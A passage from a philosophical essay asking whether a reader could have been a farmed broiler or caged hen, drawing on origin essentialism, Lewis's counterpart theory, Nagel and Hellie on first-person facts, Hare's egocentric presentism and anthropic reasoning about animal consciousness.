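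This theory of identity is much stronger than Kripke's. Dan-Cohen, a law professor, grants that medical school was once open to him, yet he denies that he could have been a doctor, because the doctor would have been someone else. That is hard to believe, and there is a simpler explanation of why people don't regret the lives they missed. In *It Might Have Been!*, McMahan describes a young philosopher who fails to get a job in a prestigious department and takes one in a weaker one. At first she regrets missing the better job, but then she falls in love with a colleague and they have a child. She stops regretting it, because if she had got the better job, that child would not exist. She could have had either job and been the same person, and only what she cares about has changed. The same could be true of Gauguin, in which case his lack of regret does not show that the bank teller would have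 been someone else.

A hen has no career to define her, so Dan-Cohen's reason for thinking that a different life would belong to someone else does not apply. McMahan's reason for not regretting having missed a better life hardly applies either, because it depends on what he calls distinctive interests, such as how things go with a particular spouse. He contrasts these with generic interests, such as avoiding suffering, which a person would have in any life. A caged hen's interests seem to be mostly generic, and a life outside the cage would satisfy them better.

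Dan-Cohen also warns against reading too much into the absence of regret. He imagines a lifelong swindler who realises in old age how nasty his life has been. The swindler cannot coherently wish he had been someone honest, but he can still judge that his life was bad. In the same way, a broiler chicken's life can be bad even if she could not have been anything else.

### Luck without an exchange

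Andrew Latus has argued, against Rescher and Hurley, that constitutive luck is coherent. On his account, luck involves chance, value and a lack of control, and none of these obviously requires a person to have existed beforehand. The reader's conception seems to meet all three conditions. One sperm in millions reached the ovum, the reader had no say in it, and if the reader's life is good, much of value depended on it. The broiler's conception was equally chancy and outside her control, and it mattered to her too, although it may have been bad for her.

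So an account of this kind applies to both species, but the reader's luck and the broiler's are separate, not two outcomes of the same chance event. If the reader had not been conceived, the reader would never have existed, and there was never a chance of the reader existing as a chicken. At most, the account implies that it is lucky that the reader exists, not that the reader is lucky not to be the broiler.

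Lippert-Rasmussen grants that people may not be able to change their origins, but he doubts that this limits how well or badly their lives could have gone. Genes can change before or after conception, and the society a child grows up in can vary enormously, including in which traits it rewards as talents. He therefore doubts that anyone can point to another individual who is better or worse off and correctly say, "I could not have been at that level."

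If he is right, the reader can replace the exchange claim with the more modest claim that each of us could have had a life as good or as bad as the other's. The reader could clearly have had a life as bad as the broiler's, since some human beings live in constant pain and die young. It is much less clear that the broiler could have had a life as good as the reader's. If a good life consists of pleasure and freedom from pain, a well-kept chicken might get close. If it also requires friendship, knowledge and plans for the future, she would need a very different brain, and it is doubtful whether a bird with that brain would still be her. Lippert-Rasmussen's examples are about people, for whom this problem is much less severe.

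The half that survives the objection may be the half the reader cares about. Someone who looks at the bird and feels exposed to the same kind of suffering is right, even though they could never have been a chicken.

### Unlucky compared with whom?

Levy (2019), in *Putting the Luck Back Into Moral Luck*, thinks that there can be luck where nothing could have been different. He holds that most luck requires that things might easily have gone another way, but he also describes "nonchancy luck". A trait is luck of this kind for someone if it matters to them, they have no direct control over it, and it is relatively uncommon in a relevant reference group. His example is a person born with a severe disability. There may be no possible world in which that person lacks the disability, but they are still unlucky because most of their contemporaries do not have it.

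This looks like a promising way to explain how a broiler could be unlucky, since it does not require that she could have been something else. But whether she is unlucky depends on which group we compare her to. Every bird in her flock is a broiler, so compared with them, she is not unlucky to be one. She might be unlucky compared with them if she is painfully lame, because painful lameness seems to affect only a minority of broilers.

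Suppose we compare her with people as well. Britain slaughters about 1.1 billion broilers a year at around 35 days old, so roughly 105 million are alive at any moment (1.1 billion × 35 ÷ 365). About 69 million people live in Britain, so broilers make up about 60% of the combined group, and being one is normal rather than unlucky. If the group is every animal that can feel pain, humans are extremely rare, so the reader counts as very lucky. The broiler still doesn't count as unlucky, because a short life is common among animals.

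A farmed chicken is unlucky only if the group she is compared with consists mainly of creatures who live much better than she does, such as human beings. But anyone who groups her with human beings and leaves out other chickens needs a reason. The luck argument was meant to persuade people that her life and theirs belong in one comparison, so it cannot use that claim as a premise.

Levy's test also implies that the more birds farmers keep in a bad condition, the less unlucky each bird is to be in it, because the condition becomes more common. That may be acceptable as an account of the word "luck", but it would be a strange basis for a moral complaint, because a farmer could weaken the complaint by breeding more birds.

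### Lewis and poor Fred

David Lewis tried to make literal sense of the thought behind the exchange claim. In *On the Plurality of Worlds* (1986), he imagines someone who looks at an unfortunate man and thinks: I might have been poor Fred, and how lucky I am that I'm not. This person is keeping the world the same, with Fred still miserable and someone more fortunate still looking at him, and changing only which of them is "me".

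Some philosophers would explain this with haecceities, so that different individuals could have filled the places in the same pattern of lives. Lewis thought he could explain it with fewer assumptions. On his theory, each individual exists in only one possible world. It is true that a dentist might have been a baker because some other world contains a baker who resembles her in the ways that matter. Lewis calls that baker her counterpart. Which resemblances matter depends on what the speakers are talking about. Lewis also allows a person's counterpart to live in the same world as that person. If Fred is enough like me, then Fred, just as he is, counts as a way I might have been.

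The argument from distinctness does not work against this version of the exchange claim. A person's counterpart is only similar to that person, so "I might have been Fred" does not require a world in which two people are one. Lewis also thought that origin essentialists are right while they are making their case, because talking about origins creates a context in which only someone with the same origin counts as a counterpart. If somebody then asks how things would have been if a stork had brought Saul Kripke, the context shifts and the question makes sense.

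The theory doesn't restrict counterparts to one species. The reader and the broiler can both feel pain, and neither had any say in being born. In a conversation where only these resemblances matter, the broiler can count as the reader's counterpart, which makes it true that the reader might have been her. The same claim is false in a conversation about ancestry.

The exchange claim is easy to establish this way, but it adds little to the argument. It is true because there is a bird who resembles the reader in certain respects and whose life is bad. This gives someone who thought those resemblances unimportant no reason to change their mind, and someone who already thought them important could have pointed to the bird's pain without the exchange claim.

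### One hen and three other lives

Consider a laying hen in a conventional cage, and three ways in which things might have been different for her.

| Alternative | Her actual sperm and egg? | What origin essentialists can say |
|---|---|---|
| This hen lives in a sanctuary | Yes | Possible |
| This hen has an altered genome and much greater capacities | Yes, with changes | Disputed |
| This hen is the reader | No | Impossible |

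Kripke's method makes it easy to imagine the hen in a sanctuary. History goes as it did until she is a day old, and then someone buys her and takes her to a place with grass and a barn. She is obviously the same bird. Rescher, Hurley and Dan-Cohen all asked for a subject who exists whether or not the lucky event happens, and this hen does. So it can be bad luck for her that she is on a farm, even if it cannot be bad luck for her that she is a hen. Some theorists of luck might call it a misfortune instead, because very few hens ever reach a sanctuary and she was always likely to end up in the cage, but she is still worse off than she herself could have been.

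It is harder to say whether a hen with an altered genome would be the same individual. Suppose someone had edited the fertilised egg she came from so that she grew a far larger brain and could learn a language. She would still have come from the same sperm and egg. Kripke says that he might have been deformed if someone had damaged the fertilised egg he came from. If he would have been the same person despite the damage, the hen might be the same bird despite the improvement. But he also thinks that things have essential properties besides their origin. A table is essentially a table, so if the carpenter had made the wood into a vase, that table would never have existed. Many philosophers say that a dog is essentially a dog. If the hen is essentially a hen, a large enough change to her genes would have produced a different animal in her place. McMahan allows that even a major injury to an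 embryo could cause one individual to exist instead of another.

There may be no exact point at which the edits become too many, since Kripke accepts that it can be vague whether a property is essential. Enlarging the brain of an adult hen, like enhancing the intelligence of a chimpanzee in McMahan's example, would raise a different question. The hen would already exist, and she might survive the change even if she could not have started life that way.

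Origin essentialists reject the third alternative because the hen and the reader came from different cells. People who are unsure whether origins are essential can still reject it because the hen and the reader are two individuals. The alternative is true only under a loose counterpart relation like Lewis's, and on that reading it describes the world exactly as it is.

Suppose the reader's life is worth 100, the hen's life in the cage 5, and her life in the sanctuary 40. Of the 95-point gap between the reader's life and the hen's caged life, 35 is welfare that this same hen could have had but lost because of the cage. The other 60 is a loss to her only if she could have had much greater capacities and still been herself. If she could not, the reader's life is still better than the best life she could have had, but her lack of the other 60 is not bad luck.

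The figure of 35 applies to a hen who has already hatched. It is harder to say whether she can complain of being bred for the cage, because she would never have existed without the egg industry.

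## The question "why am I this creature and not another?"

Someone can accept that their parents' child could never have hatched from an egg and still feel that something needs explaining. A dentist who grew up in Leeds may wonder why, out of billions of people and many more birds, she is that particular dentist. Kripke's argument concerns what could have happened to a particular human being, but she is puzzled about why she is that human being in the first place.

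Sudbery observes in *Why am I me? and why is my world so classical?* that children often ask "Why am I me?" He thinks they are expressing a sense that it could have been otherwise.

### A complete description with something missing

Thomas Nagel's 1965 version of the puzzle starts with a description of the whole world that doesn't use words like "I", "here" and "now". It covers every physical thing and every person, including Nagel, with all their memories, thoughts and sensations. Nagel thought it would still omit which of these people he is, or "the fact that I am Thomas Nagel" (quoted in List, 2023, *A quadrilemma for theories of consciousness*). The same description would include every broiler in Britain and the pain in her legs, but readers could not learn from it which of these creatures they are.

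Nagel returned to the subject in *The View from Nowhere* (1986), where he calls himself TN. Each of us can picture the world from no particular position in it, and in that picture we appear as one person among many. Nagel calls the subject who forms this picture the objective self. TN is a small and unremarkable part of the world, so it can seem strange to Nagel that he, the subject picturing the whole, should be TN. Anyone who can think about the world impersonally has an objective self, and Nagel did not think it was a second being living inside TN. The puzzle comes from being able to take the personal and impersonal views at once.

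The reader and the broiler probably could not have exchanged objective selves, because the broiler presumably cannot think of the world as containing herself among others and so does not have an objective self.

Benj Hellie's 2013 version, which he calls the vertiginous question, is about experience and so may apply to her too. In *The Personalized A-Theory of Time and Perspective*, Conitzer (2020) restates it as the question of why, of all subjects, the one who corresponds to the human being Benj Hellie is the one whose experiences are "live". Other people's headaches are real, for example, but I feel only one person's.

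In an example from Caspar Hare, a great deal seems to depend on which person you are. You wake up after a train crash, unable to remember your name. You know that you are one of two people, A and B, and that A is about to have extremely painful surgery, so you hope to be B. You can know every relevant objective fact about both of them and still not know whether you will be the one in pain.

Hare explains this hope with a theory he calls egocentric presentism. On this theory, only some experiences have a property called presence, and they all belong to one subject, me. Other people's pains exist but are not present. If you hope to be B, you hope that B's experiences are the present ones, which is a further fact that the objective description left open.

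### The trivial answer

Many philosophers think the puzzle comes from how the word "I" works. It refers to whoever says it. So if Tony Sudbery asks why he is Tony Sudbery and not Mick Jagger, he is asking why Tony Sudbery is Tony Sudbery and not a different person, and the trivial answer is that everything is itself. If the broiler could talk and asked why she is herself, she would get the same answer.

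This can't be a full account of the train crash, because the patient who hears "You are B" has clearly learned something. The usual explanation is that they have gained self-locating knowledge. In *The Problem of De Se Attitudes*, Feit and Capone (2013) describe the beliefs involved as irreducibly about the way the believer herself is, and say that people express them with "I".

John Perry has a famous example of such a belief. He once followed a trail of sugar around a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn sack to tell him he was making a mess. Eventually he realised that he was the shopper. He had believed all along that the shopper with the torn sack was making a mess, but he stopped and rearranged his own sack only when he came to believe "I am making a mess". He had learned no extra fact about the supermarket.

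David Lewis made the point with two gods who know every fact about the world they live in. One lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, and the other lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts. Lewis thought that each god could still not know which of the two he was. If he found out, he would learn his own place in the world but nothing new about what the world is like. In the same way, a visitor can have a complete street map of a town and still not know where they are on it.

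In the hospital case, suppose A and B both wake up without their memories, and each hopes to be B. When they find out who they are, A is horrified and B is relieved. A nurse who knew the patients' names all along learns nothing, because A was always going to have the surgery. The patients' ignorance and hope were both about their own place in the world. A deflationist, who thinks the puzzle has only this trivial answer, can therefore explain why each patient cares so much without supposing that the nurse's knowledge was incomplete.

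Philosophers still disagree about what a self-locating belief is a belief in. *First-Person Propositions* (Caie and Ninan, 2025) describes the two main options. Belief may relate a person to a proposition, whose truth value does not vary from one individual to another, or to a property, which may be true of one individual and false of another. Lewis chose properties, so on his view the patient who is relieved to be B ascribes to himself the property of being B. Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever deny that beliefs about oneself require any change to the theory of what people believe.

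### What Hellie thinks this leaves out

The trivial answer turns Hellie's question into "Why are Hellie's experiences live from Hellie's perspective?", which is hardly worth asking. Hellie replies with a parable about two situations. One fits a view of the whole constellation of subjects, in which everyone has experiences and nobody's stand out. The other fits the view of a single subject embedded in the world. The trivial answer suits the first view, but Hellie thinks the embedded view describes consciousness better and that one subject's experiences really do stand out in it.

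Conitzer illustrates what "standing out" means by comparing it with time. Suppose he went through airport security yesterday and is writing a paper today. The writing seems to be happening in a way that the security check is not. Some philosophers, known as A-theorists, take this seriously and hold that one moment really is *now*. But David's breakfast in Australia, which is happening at the same time as the writing, seems to be missing from Conitzer's experience in much the same way as the security check. Conitzer argues that anyone who thinks the present moment is special for this reason should think that one person's perspective is special too. He recognises that the argument works equally well in reverse, so someone who finds it incredible that one person's perspective is special has a reason to deny that the present moment is.

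Hellie has a point against Lewis and Perry, whose characters don't know which person or god they are. Hellie knows that he is Hellie and still asks the question, so his complaint is not that he lacks this kind of knowledge.

But the deflationist has a good reply. Every subject in the constellation has one set of experiences that seems live to them and no direct access to anybody else's. Any of them who could reflect on this would be inclined to ask Hellie's question and to feel that the trivial answer had missed something. So the impersonal description already explains why people find the question gripping. This does not prove that there is no further fact, but it makes the feeling weak evidence for one.

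Those who believe in the further fact may have to accept that nobody can explain it. DeBrota and List (2026), in *Consciousness, Quantum Mechanics, and the Limits of Scientific Objectivism*, allow that Hellie's question may have no satisfactory answer. They suggest that it could still be a fact, even if a brute one, that I am having my experiences rather than anyone else's.

### Imagining being Napoleon

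People who believe they could have been someone else can often imagine it. Bernard Williams examined this in "Imagination and the Self" (1966), using the example of being Napoleon. A person can picture the battlefield at Austerlitz from horseback and imagine the feel of the cockaded hat on their head. Williams thought this was an imaginative performance, rather like that of an actor playing Napoleon. The actor can perform very well without anyone concluding that he might have been Napoleon. A person who imagines Napoleon's life this way learns something about what it may have been like from within, but not whether they could have been him.

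Williams then asked what such a possibility would consist of. Suppose that I had been Napoleon, with his body, memories and ambitions, and none of my own. All that could be left of me is a bare centre of consciousness, and Napoleon already had one. It is very hard to say how that world would differ from the actual past.

Zeno Vendler agreed that nothing about Napoleon would have to change, but drew the opposite lesson in *The Matter of Minds* (1984). He argued that if I can imagine being another person without altering anything about him, the "I" in that imagining cannot be the human being others call by my name. Vendler thought of it as a pure subject, with no content of its own. He held that this subject's experiences are only contingently those of Zeno Vendler, and that it makes sense to think they might have been someone else's.

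Vendler is right that we can imagine another life from within without putting our own body or biography into it, but this may be a fact only about imagination. We can picture an empty beach without picturing anyone there to see it, and we would not infer that an invisible observer was there. Likewise, leaving my name and history out when I imagine Napoleon's life does not show that a nameless part of me could have lived it.

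A reader can likewise try to imagine the dim light around the broiler and the ache in her legs, and may get some of it right. This helps them understand how bad her life is, whether Williams or Vendler is correct.

### Four claims that cannot all be true

If there are further facts about who I am, they are hard to fit into an ordinary picture of the world. In *The first-personal argument against physicalism*, List argues that the third-personal facts, which are the same from everyone's point of view, do not settle the first-personal ones. In his paper on the quadrilemma he sets out four claims that each seem plausible:

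- **First-person realism:** every conscious subject has first-personal facts, such as the fact that *I* am in pain.
- **Non-solipsism:** more than one conscious subject is real.
- **Non-fragmentation:** all the facts that hold in a world can hold together.
- **One world:** reality consists of a single world.

List thinks that many non-human animals are plausibly conscious, so the reader and the broiler can illustrate the conflict. Let X be everything the reader is experiencing now, and Y everything the bird is experiencing. "I am in state X" is a fact for the reader, and "I am in state Y" is a fact for the bird, even though she cannot put it into words. No single subject could be in two complete states of mind at once, so these two facts cannot both hold in one coherent world.

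The natural response is that "I am in X" is true from one perspective and "I am in Y" is true from another, so the two don't contradict each other. List agrees, but he points out that these are third-personal facts. The bird's owner, the reader and a passing stranger could all accept them, but the reader could not learn from them which perspective is their own.

So anyone who has a view on the matter must give up at least one claim, and each choice has a cost.

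| Claim to drop | What reality is like without it | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| First-person realism | "I am in pain" reports the same fact as "the reader is in pain" | Nagel's missing fact does not exist |
| Non-solipsism | Only my experiences are first-personally present | I am unique, for no apparent reason |
| Non-fragmentation | There is one world, but its facts do not all fit together | The world as a whole is incoherent |
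| One world | Each subject has a world of their own | There are as many worlds as conscious subjects |

Most philosophers of mind drop first-person realism, whether or not they notice. This includes ordinary dualists, who add conscious experiences to the physical inventory of the world. The expanded inventory is still the same for everyone and doesn't identify which subject is me. DeBrota and List quote Nagel's similar point about souls, that it is as hard to see how a mental substance could have a subjective point of view in an objective world as how a physical one could.

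List places Hare among those who give up non-solipsism. Hare's solipsism is mild, since he accepts that other people have minds and thoughts. But Kit Fine called it "metaphysically preposterous" to suppose that one's own standpoint is that of reality itself. Fine thought that people who believe in first-person facts should accept a fragmented world instead, though he did not endorse such facts himself. List tentatively prefers to give up the assumption that there is a single world. In *The many-worlds theory of consciousness* (2022), he proposes that subjects share all the third-personal facts but each has a separate "first-personally centred" world. All of these worlds are real, and each is present only to its own subject.

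DeBrota and List have since added another way out, in which first-personal facts hold only relative to a subject, but they doubt that it works. A complete list of what is true relative to the reader, the bird and everyone else would still leave open which of them I am. Fine also objected that the facts would have to be relative to a pure self outside the world, an idea he found "barely intelligible".

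Someone who thinks the bird's life is unfair cannot accept all of these options. The luck argument depends on the bird being a real subject who suffers, so it is incompatible with a solipsism that denies this. If we reject first-person realism, there is no further fact about why I am this creature, and hence no luck in it. The last two options also leave no room for luck, because they put the reader and the bird on an equal footing. Each has their own fragment or their own world, and neither could be said to have won the better one at the other's expense. Of the four ways out, only Hare's singles out one subject in a way that looks like the result of a lottery.

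### If presence had gone to the hen

In a passage that Conitzer quotes, Hare imagines dying as a happy philosopher after a lifetime of eating eggs without a thought, and then finding himself in a cage eighteen inches tall and twelve inches wide, with a clipped beak. He only has to imagine that there are present experiences again after his death and that they are a chicken's, not that Caspar Hare turns into a battery chicken. He calls this "a real, real nasty, metaphysical possibility".

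This seems to be what the exchange claim needs, but the claim is true here in an unexpected sense. In *Caspar Hare, On Myself, and Other, Less Important Subjects*, a review of Hare's book, McDaniel (2012) says that Hare treats the word "I" as meaning roughly "the one with present experiences", and different individuals can fit that description. England won the 1966 football World Cup by beating West Germany in the final. The winner might have been West Germany, but England could not have been West Germany. Likewise, the one with present experiences might have been a hen, but it does not follow that any human being might have been a hen.

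It is also unclear who would have been worse off if the hen had had presence instead of the philosopher. He would still have eaten his eggs and enjoyed them, and she would still have been in the same cage with the same sore feet. The only difference would have been which of them had presence, and presence itself cannot be badly off.

Hare thinks that presence affects how bad a pain is. As McDaniel describes the view, my pain is worse than someone else's equally intense and long pain simply because it is mine. Hare wants to reconcile two preferences most people have. They want less suffering overall, and they would rather boiling water scalded someone else's hand than their own. If present pains are worse, these preferences no longer conflict.

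But this would ruin the luck argument, which was meant to show that the hen's pains matter as much as equal pains felt by the reader. The hen's pains are not present, so they would matter less. A reader who relied on presence to establish step 4 would have to give up step 6.

McDaniel finds the claim about pain absurd and suggests that we can accept presence without it. There may be many kinds of presence, as there are many colours, with one for each individual's point of view. My experiences would have my kind and the hen's would have hers, and there would be no reason to say that mine count for more. In *Are You Special?*, Markosian prefers to treat presence as just a relation between an experience and the creature who has it. He thinks our evidence is that each of us is one conscious organism among many, and his examples include salamanders, snakes and seals. If he is right, the hen's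 pain is present to her in the same way that the reader's is to the reader.

### Who was entered in the draw?

Perhaps the reader needs an entrant, someone who exists apart from both lives and could have got either. *A Puzzle about Further Facts* (Conitzer, 2018) describes a case that clearly has one. A woman called Fonda wanders into a computer lab where a machine is simulating a world of humanoid agents. A monitor shows the view through the eyes of one agent, Alpha. Fonda works out that the program must contain code beyond the laws of the simulated world, because something has to determine whose view appears on the screen. A programmer could change that code to show her another agent's view without altering anything in the simulation.

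In the next case, Fonda puts on a headset that shows her Alpha's view and becomes so absorbed that she forgets the lab and her own name. She wonders why this perspective is the one that appears to her, and concludes that there must be a further fact about it. In the final case, there is no lab, and Fonda has the same thought about the real world while on a walk.

Conitzer thinks Fonda reasons well in front of the monitor. With the headset on, her conclusion is still true, but he is inclined to think she is no longer justified in believing it, because she has forgotten everything that would support it. He finds it hard to see how her evidence in the headset differs from ours in everyday life. If he is right, my sense that another creature's life might have appeared to me is no good reason to believe that it could have.

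The example also shows what a real lottery of lives would require. Suppose the lab had a headset for every agent, one of the agents was a caged hen, and a technician handed out the headsets at random. Fonda would be lucky to get Alpha, and it is easy to say who gained, because she exists before the draw and will remember who she is when she takes the headset off.

Souls could play Fonda's part. In the myth that closes Plato's *Republic*, souls waiting to be born draw lots for the order in which they will choose their next lives. They can choose animal lives as well as human ones, and Orpheus chooses to be a swan because women killed him and he doesn't want to be born of one. These souls have memories and characters, so we can understand how a life might suit him or not.

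The question is harder to understand if the soul has no qualities. Leibniz asked what good it would do a man to become king of China if he had to forget everything he had been. He thought this would be much the same as annihilating the man and creating a king of China in his place. A soul that carries nothing from one life to the next, or into its first life, seems to gain as little from being born human.

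A believer in souls can answer that the soul is what feels. On this view, a soul in a hen's body will feel the hen's pain and be worse off than if it had been in a human body, even if it had no qualities beforehand. This view is coherent, and if it is right, the exchange claim is true. But neither the train crash nor Hellie's question shows that such souls exist.

Even then, the complaint doesn't seem to be about the souls. If souls took turns, so that none spent longer in cages or in comfortable houses than any other, no soul would do better than another over its whole existence. Yet every hen's life would still be as bad as before, and the person standing outside the shed would have no less reason to be troubled by it. Equal turns would not answer her objection if she objects to what happens within that short life.

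### Haecceities and the step back

A haecceity is the supposed property of being this very individual, and it need not exist before birth. Someone who believes in haecceities can say that the reader and the hen might have swapped places while the overall pattern of lives stayed the same. This avoids the argument from distinctness, since there would still be two individuals. But it requires that a haecceity not be tied to a particular origin or species, so that the reader could have been a hen with different parents, which origin essentialists will reject.

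A haecceity, the property of being a particular individual, cannot be an entrant in the lottery either, because a property cannot hope for a good life or suffer in a bad one. The individual who has the property can suffer, but anyone who exists to have it is already a human being or a chicken, so a lottery cannot decide which they will be.

In *The Distribution Model and Its Failure* (2026), Chuming Liang rejects the idea that some special inner item has been assigned to one centre of consciousness and makes it me. If the item is itself an experience, Liang argues, it must already be given to someone in the first person, which is what it was meant to explain. If it is not an experience, it cannot make one subject differ from another. He proposes that being a first person is just a matter of how things appear from within, and that the proper question is how experience arises from a local perspective.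 Someone who believes in souls that feel would dispute the claim that only an experience could make subjects differ. But Liang's first point is hard to avoid, because anyone who says that I am this creature because I have this soul can expect to be asked why I am this soul.

Markosian closes his review by asking Hare why presence attaches to this one person's experiences and not to someone else's. He finds it difficult to see what Hare could say. The same question applies to souls and haecceities. Unless the hen's soul earned its place in an earlier life, the answer will be either that it was chance or that there is no reason, and neither justifies her place.

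But the reader could already say that nothing justifies the hen's worse life. Adding a soul changes who has the bad luck, without giving the reader any new reason to think that undeserved differences are unfair.

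## What the odds of being born human can show

Some people think the number of animals offers a clue to the puzzle. For every human birth there are very roughly 20 births of farmed mammals, 600 of farmed birds and 10 billion of insects. If a person could equally have been born as any of these creatures, the chance of being born human was about one in ten billion. Anyone who finds that too lucky to believe may suspect that the odds were better than that. Perhaps insects have no experiences, so nobody could have been born as one, and perhaps the same is true of chickens.

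The figures for mammals and birds are counts of animals slaughtered, used as a proxy for births, so they leave out animals that die on the farm. The insect figure is an estimate of how many are alive at any one time, which equals a year's births only if insects live for a year on average. But the argument depends only on animals vastly outnumbering people, which is well established.

Pruss (2017) sets out a short argument in *An argument that insects are not conscious*. If insects are conscious, we should be surprised to find that we are not insects, but if they aren't, we have no reason to be surprised. So our being human looks like very strong evidence that insects are not conscious. Pruss doesn't think this is a good argument, but he finds it hard to say where it goes wrong.

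In *Ants are not Conscious*, Standish (2008) defends a more careful version. He compares animals by body weight, because "ants" covers a whole family of species and "humans" only one. Small animals are far more common than large ones, and he estimates that if every animal down to a microscopic worm were conscious, only about one conscious animal in 100,000 would weigh more than 10 kilograms. From this he derives 99.7% confidence that they are not all conscious. For animals the size of ants and larger, he gets 99%. For mammals, down to a two-gram shrew, he gets only about 90%, which he does not count as significant. The smallest hummingbirds also weigh about two grams, so his formula gives equally weak evidence that not all birds are conscious, and even weaker evidence that chickens in particular are not.

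### Two rules for counting oneself

Both arguments use the philosopher Nick Bostrom's self-sampling assumption. Under this rule, people should reason as if they were a random sample from their reference class, the group of observers they count themselves among for this purpose.

Suppose a vet is considering two hypotheses. The first is that only humans are sentient, and the second is that farmed mammals and birds are sentient too. What she knows about brains and behaviour makes her 99% confident of the second. She then counts being human as evidence, as if she were a random sentient creature. On the first hypothesis, such a creature is certain to be human. On the second, each human birth is one of 621 sentient births (1 human, 20 farmed mammals and 600 farmed birds), so the chance is 1 in 621. Being human therefore favours the first hypothesis by 621 to 1. Her odds for the second were 99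 to 1 and become 99 to 621, so her confidence in it falls to about 14%, even though she has learned nothing new about the animals.

The self-indication assumption prevents this. It is the rule that your existence is a reason to favour hypotheses on which many observers exist, and Bradley (2005) discusses it in *No doomsday argument without knowledge of birth rank*. *Alternatives to the self-indication assumption are doomed* (2024) gives the rationale that a universe with more people is more likely to contain any particular person. The second hypothesis has 621 times as many sentient creatures, so the vet should multiply its odds by 621 because she exists, then divide them by 621 because she is human.

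| | Only humans sentient | Farmed mammals and birds too |
|---|---|---|
| Odds from brains and behaviour | 1 | 99 |
| Sentient births per human birth | 1 | 621 |
| Chance that a random one is human | 1 | 1/621 |
| Odds using self-sampling alone | 1 | 0.16 |
| Odds using self-indication as well | 1 | 99 |

The two effects cancel exactly, and they would do so for insects or for any other number of animals.

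Each rule has implausible consequences elsewhere. Suppose physicists have two theories of the universe with equally good evidence, and one implies a trillion times as many observers as the other. Someone who uses self-indication will be almost certain of that theory before any experiment to decide between them. Self-sampling on its own leads to the doomsday argument. It would be surprising to find oneself among the first hundred billion or so people if trillions were still to come, so humanity will probably end fairly soon. Self-indication also cancels that argument, and *Alternatives to the self-indication assumption are doomed* argues that anyone who rejects self-indication must accept the doomsday argument.

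### Who belongs in the count

A birth is an odd unit for this purpose because it gives a chicken that lives for five weeks the same weight as a person who lives for 73 years. If all 600 birds lived for 35 days, like British broilers, they would live for 21,000 days in total, compared with about 26,600 for the person. A day chosen at random from all these lives would therefore be more likely to come from the person's life than from a bird's. Laying hens and cattle live longer than broilers, so the true ratio favours the animals more than this, but it is far below 621 to 1. *Mindless Sensationalism* suggests weighting each kind of brain by how much conscious experience it produces. If human brains produce most conscious experience, being human is unsurprising even if ants are conscious.

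A common objection is that the same reasoning supports solipsism. If I am the only sentient being, I was certain to find myself being me, whereas if all eight billion living people are sentient, the chance was one in eight billion. That seems to favour solipsism by eight billion to one, which is absurd.

The objection is weaker than it looks. "Only one human being is sentient" could be true in eight billion ways, and before I take into account who I am, I have no reason to think the sentient one is me. Dividing the small initial probability of solipsism among eight billion candidates cancels the boost from learning who I am. The vet's first hypothesis is different, because there are reasons to single out human beings apart from her being one, such as language and the size of their brains. But those reasons have to be good. If she suspected that only humans were sentient just because she was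 human, the same cancellation would apply.

Another objection is that only a human could make the argument. A stranger who overheard the vet would learn nothing about chickens from the fact that she is human, because the speaker would be human on either hypothesis. The vet may answer that her position differs from the stranger's, because she could have been one of the creatures that never ask the question. Whether she has better evidence than the stranger depends on whether such creatures belong in her reference class. If the class includes only those who can ask the question, all its members are human on both hypotheses, and the number of animals makes no difference.

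Pruss worries that this restriction is ad hoc. If we can leave out creatures less intelligent than we are, we could leave out everyone who isn't exactly as intelligent as we are. Standish adds that a class limited to those who can understand such arguments might not include all humans. *Anomalous Observers in the Subjectively Identical Reference Class* (2013) describes the reference class as the observers so similar to us "that we could be, or could have been, any of them". That definition would make membership depend on the exchange claim, so the vet couldn't use the number of chickens until she had shown that she could have been a chicken.

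### Why you are not part of a whale

Builes and Hare (2023), in *Why Aren't I Part of a Whale?*, test this kind of reasoning on a stranger subject, but they start with an ordinary example. A prisoner knows that he is in either the West Prison or the East Prison. He thinks it equally likely that the West holds 99 times as many prisoners as the East or that both hold the same number. Then he learns that he is in the East. If the West held 99 times as many, only one prisoner in a hundred would be in the East, so his confidence in that possibility should fall from 1 in 2 to 1 in 51. The vet who discovers that she is human seems to be in the same position.

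Some philosophers hold three views: any collection of material things makes up a further thing, people have a finite number of smallest parts, and whether a thing is conscious depends only on the thing itself, not on its surroundings. On the first view, all of Barack Obama except one skin cell is a thing. It is just like the man who would have existed if that cell had been missing. That man would have been conscious, so on the third view this thing is conscious too. The same reasoning gives another conscious thing for almost every small part we might leave out.

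A body with n smallest parts contains 2ⁿ − 1 collections of them, so each extra part roughly doubles the number. One of the two authors weighs about 20 kilograms more than the other and has about 2 × 10²⁷ more atoms, so his body contains more than 2 to the power of 2 × 10²⁷ times as many collections. The largest whale contains far more collections than any person. If the three views are true, nearly all the conscious beings on Earth are parts of that whale. Since you are not one of them, you should be almost certain that at least one of the views is false, though the whale, from her position, might reasonably conclude the opposite.

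Builes and Hare both reject this argument, for different reasons. Builes finds it plausible that learning only who or where you are should never change your confidence about matters that don't concern your own position. Hare accepts that it can, but objects to counting every being separately. The overlapping beings in one person's body all have exactly the same experiences, so he counts them as a single answer to the question "Which am I?"

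Builes's principle would also let the vet keep her opinion of chickens, since the number of sentient species is not a fact about her position. Hare's solution probably would not, because two hens in neighbouring cages have different experiences and so remain two possible answers.

### A chance or a state of uncertainty

"The chance that I was born human" can mean two things. It can mean a physical chance, like the chance that a roulette ball lands on red. For there to have been one, some process must have been able to end with this same individual as either a human or a chicken. Unless souls wait for bodies, there was no such process, so there was no physical chance of 1 in 621. (A person choosing principles behind a veil of ignorance can simply stipulate a chance, which is a different exercise.)

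A probability can also be a credence, or degree of confidence, and people can be unsure about things that could not have been otherwise. One of Pruss's readers objected that "I" cannot be separated from my origins. Pruss was sympathetic, but he replied with an example in which someone uses DNA evidence to work out whether Darth Vader is his father. If origins are essential, the answer could not have been otherwise, but he can still be 70% confident that Vader is his father. So the failure of the exchange claim does not refute the argument from numbers if the argument's probabilities are credences.

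The basis for such credences is much less clear. In *Against Self-Location*, Adlam (2024) distinguishes two kinds of uncertainty about where or when one is. Someone who wakes without an alarm doesn't know what time it is, but a biological process determined when they woke, and they can base their guess on how that process usually goes. In *Questioning Self-Location*, Adlam describes a case of the other kind. Scientists put you to sleep, create seven duplicates of you, dye their hair in the seven colours of the rainbow and destroy your original body. When you wake up, you don't know which duplicate you are. Physical processes explain why each duplicate exists and has its hair colour, but no further process determined which one you are.

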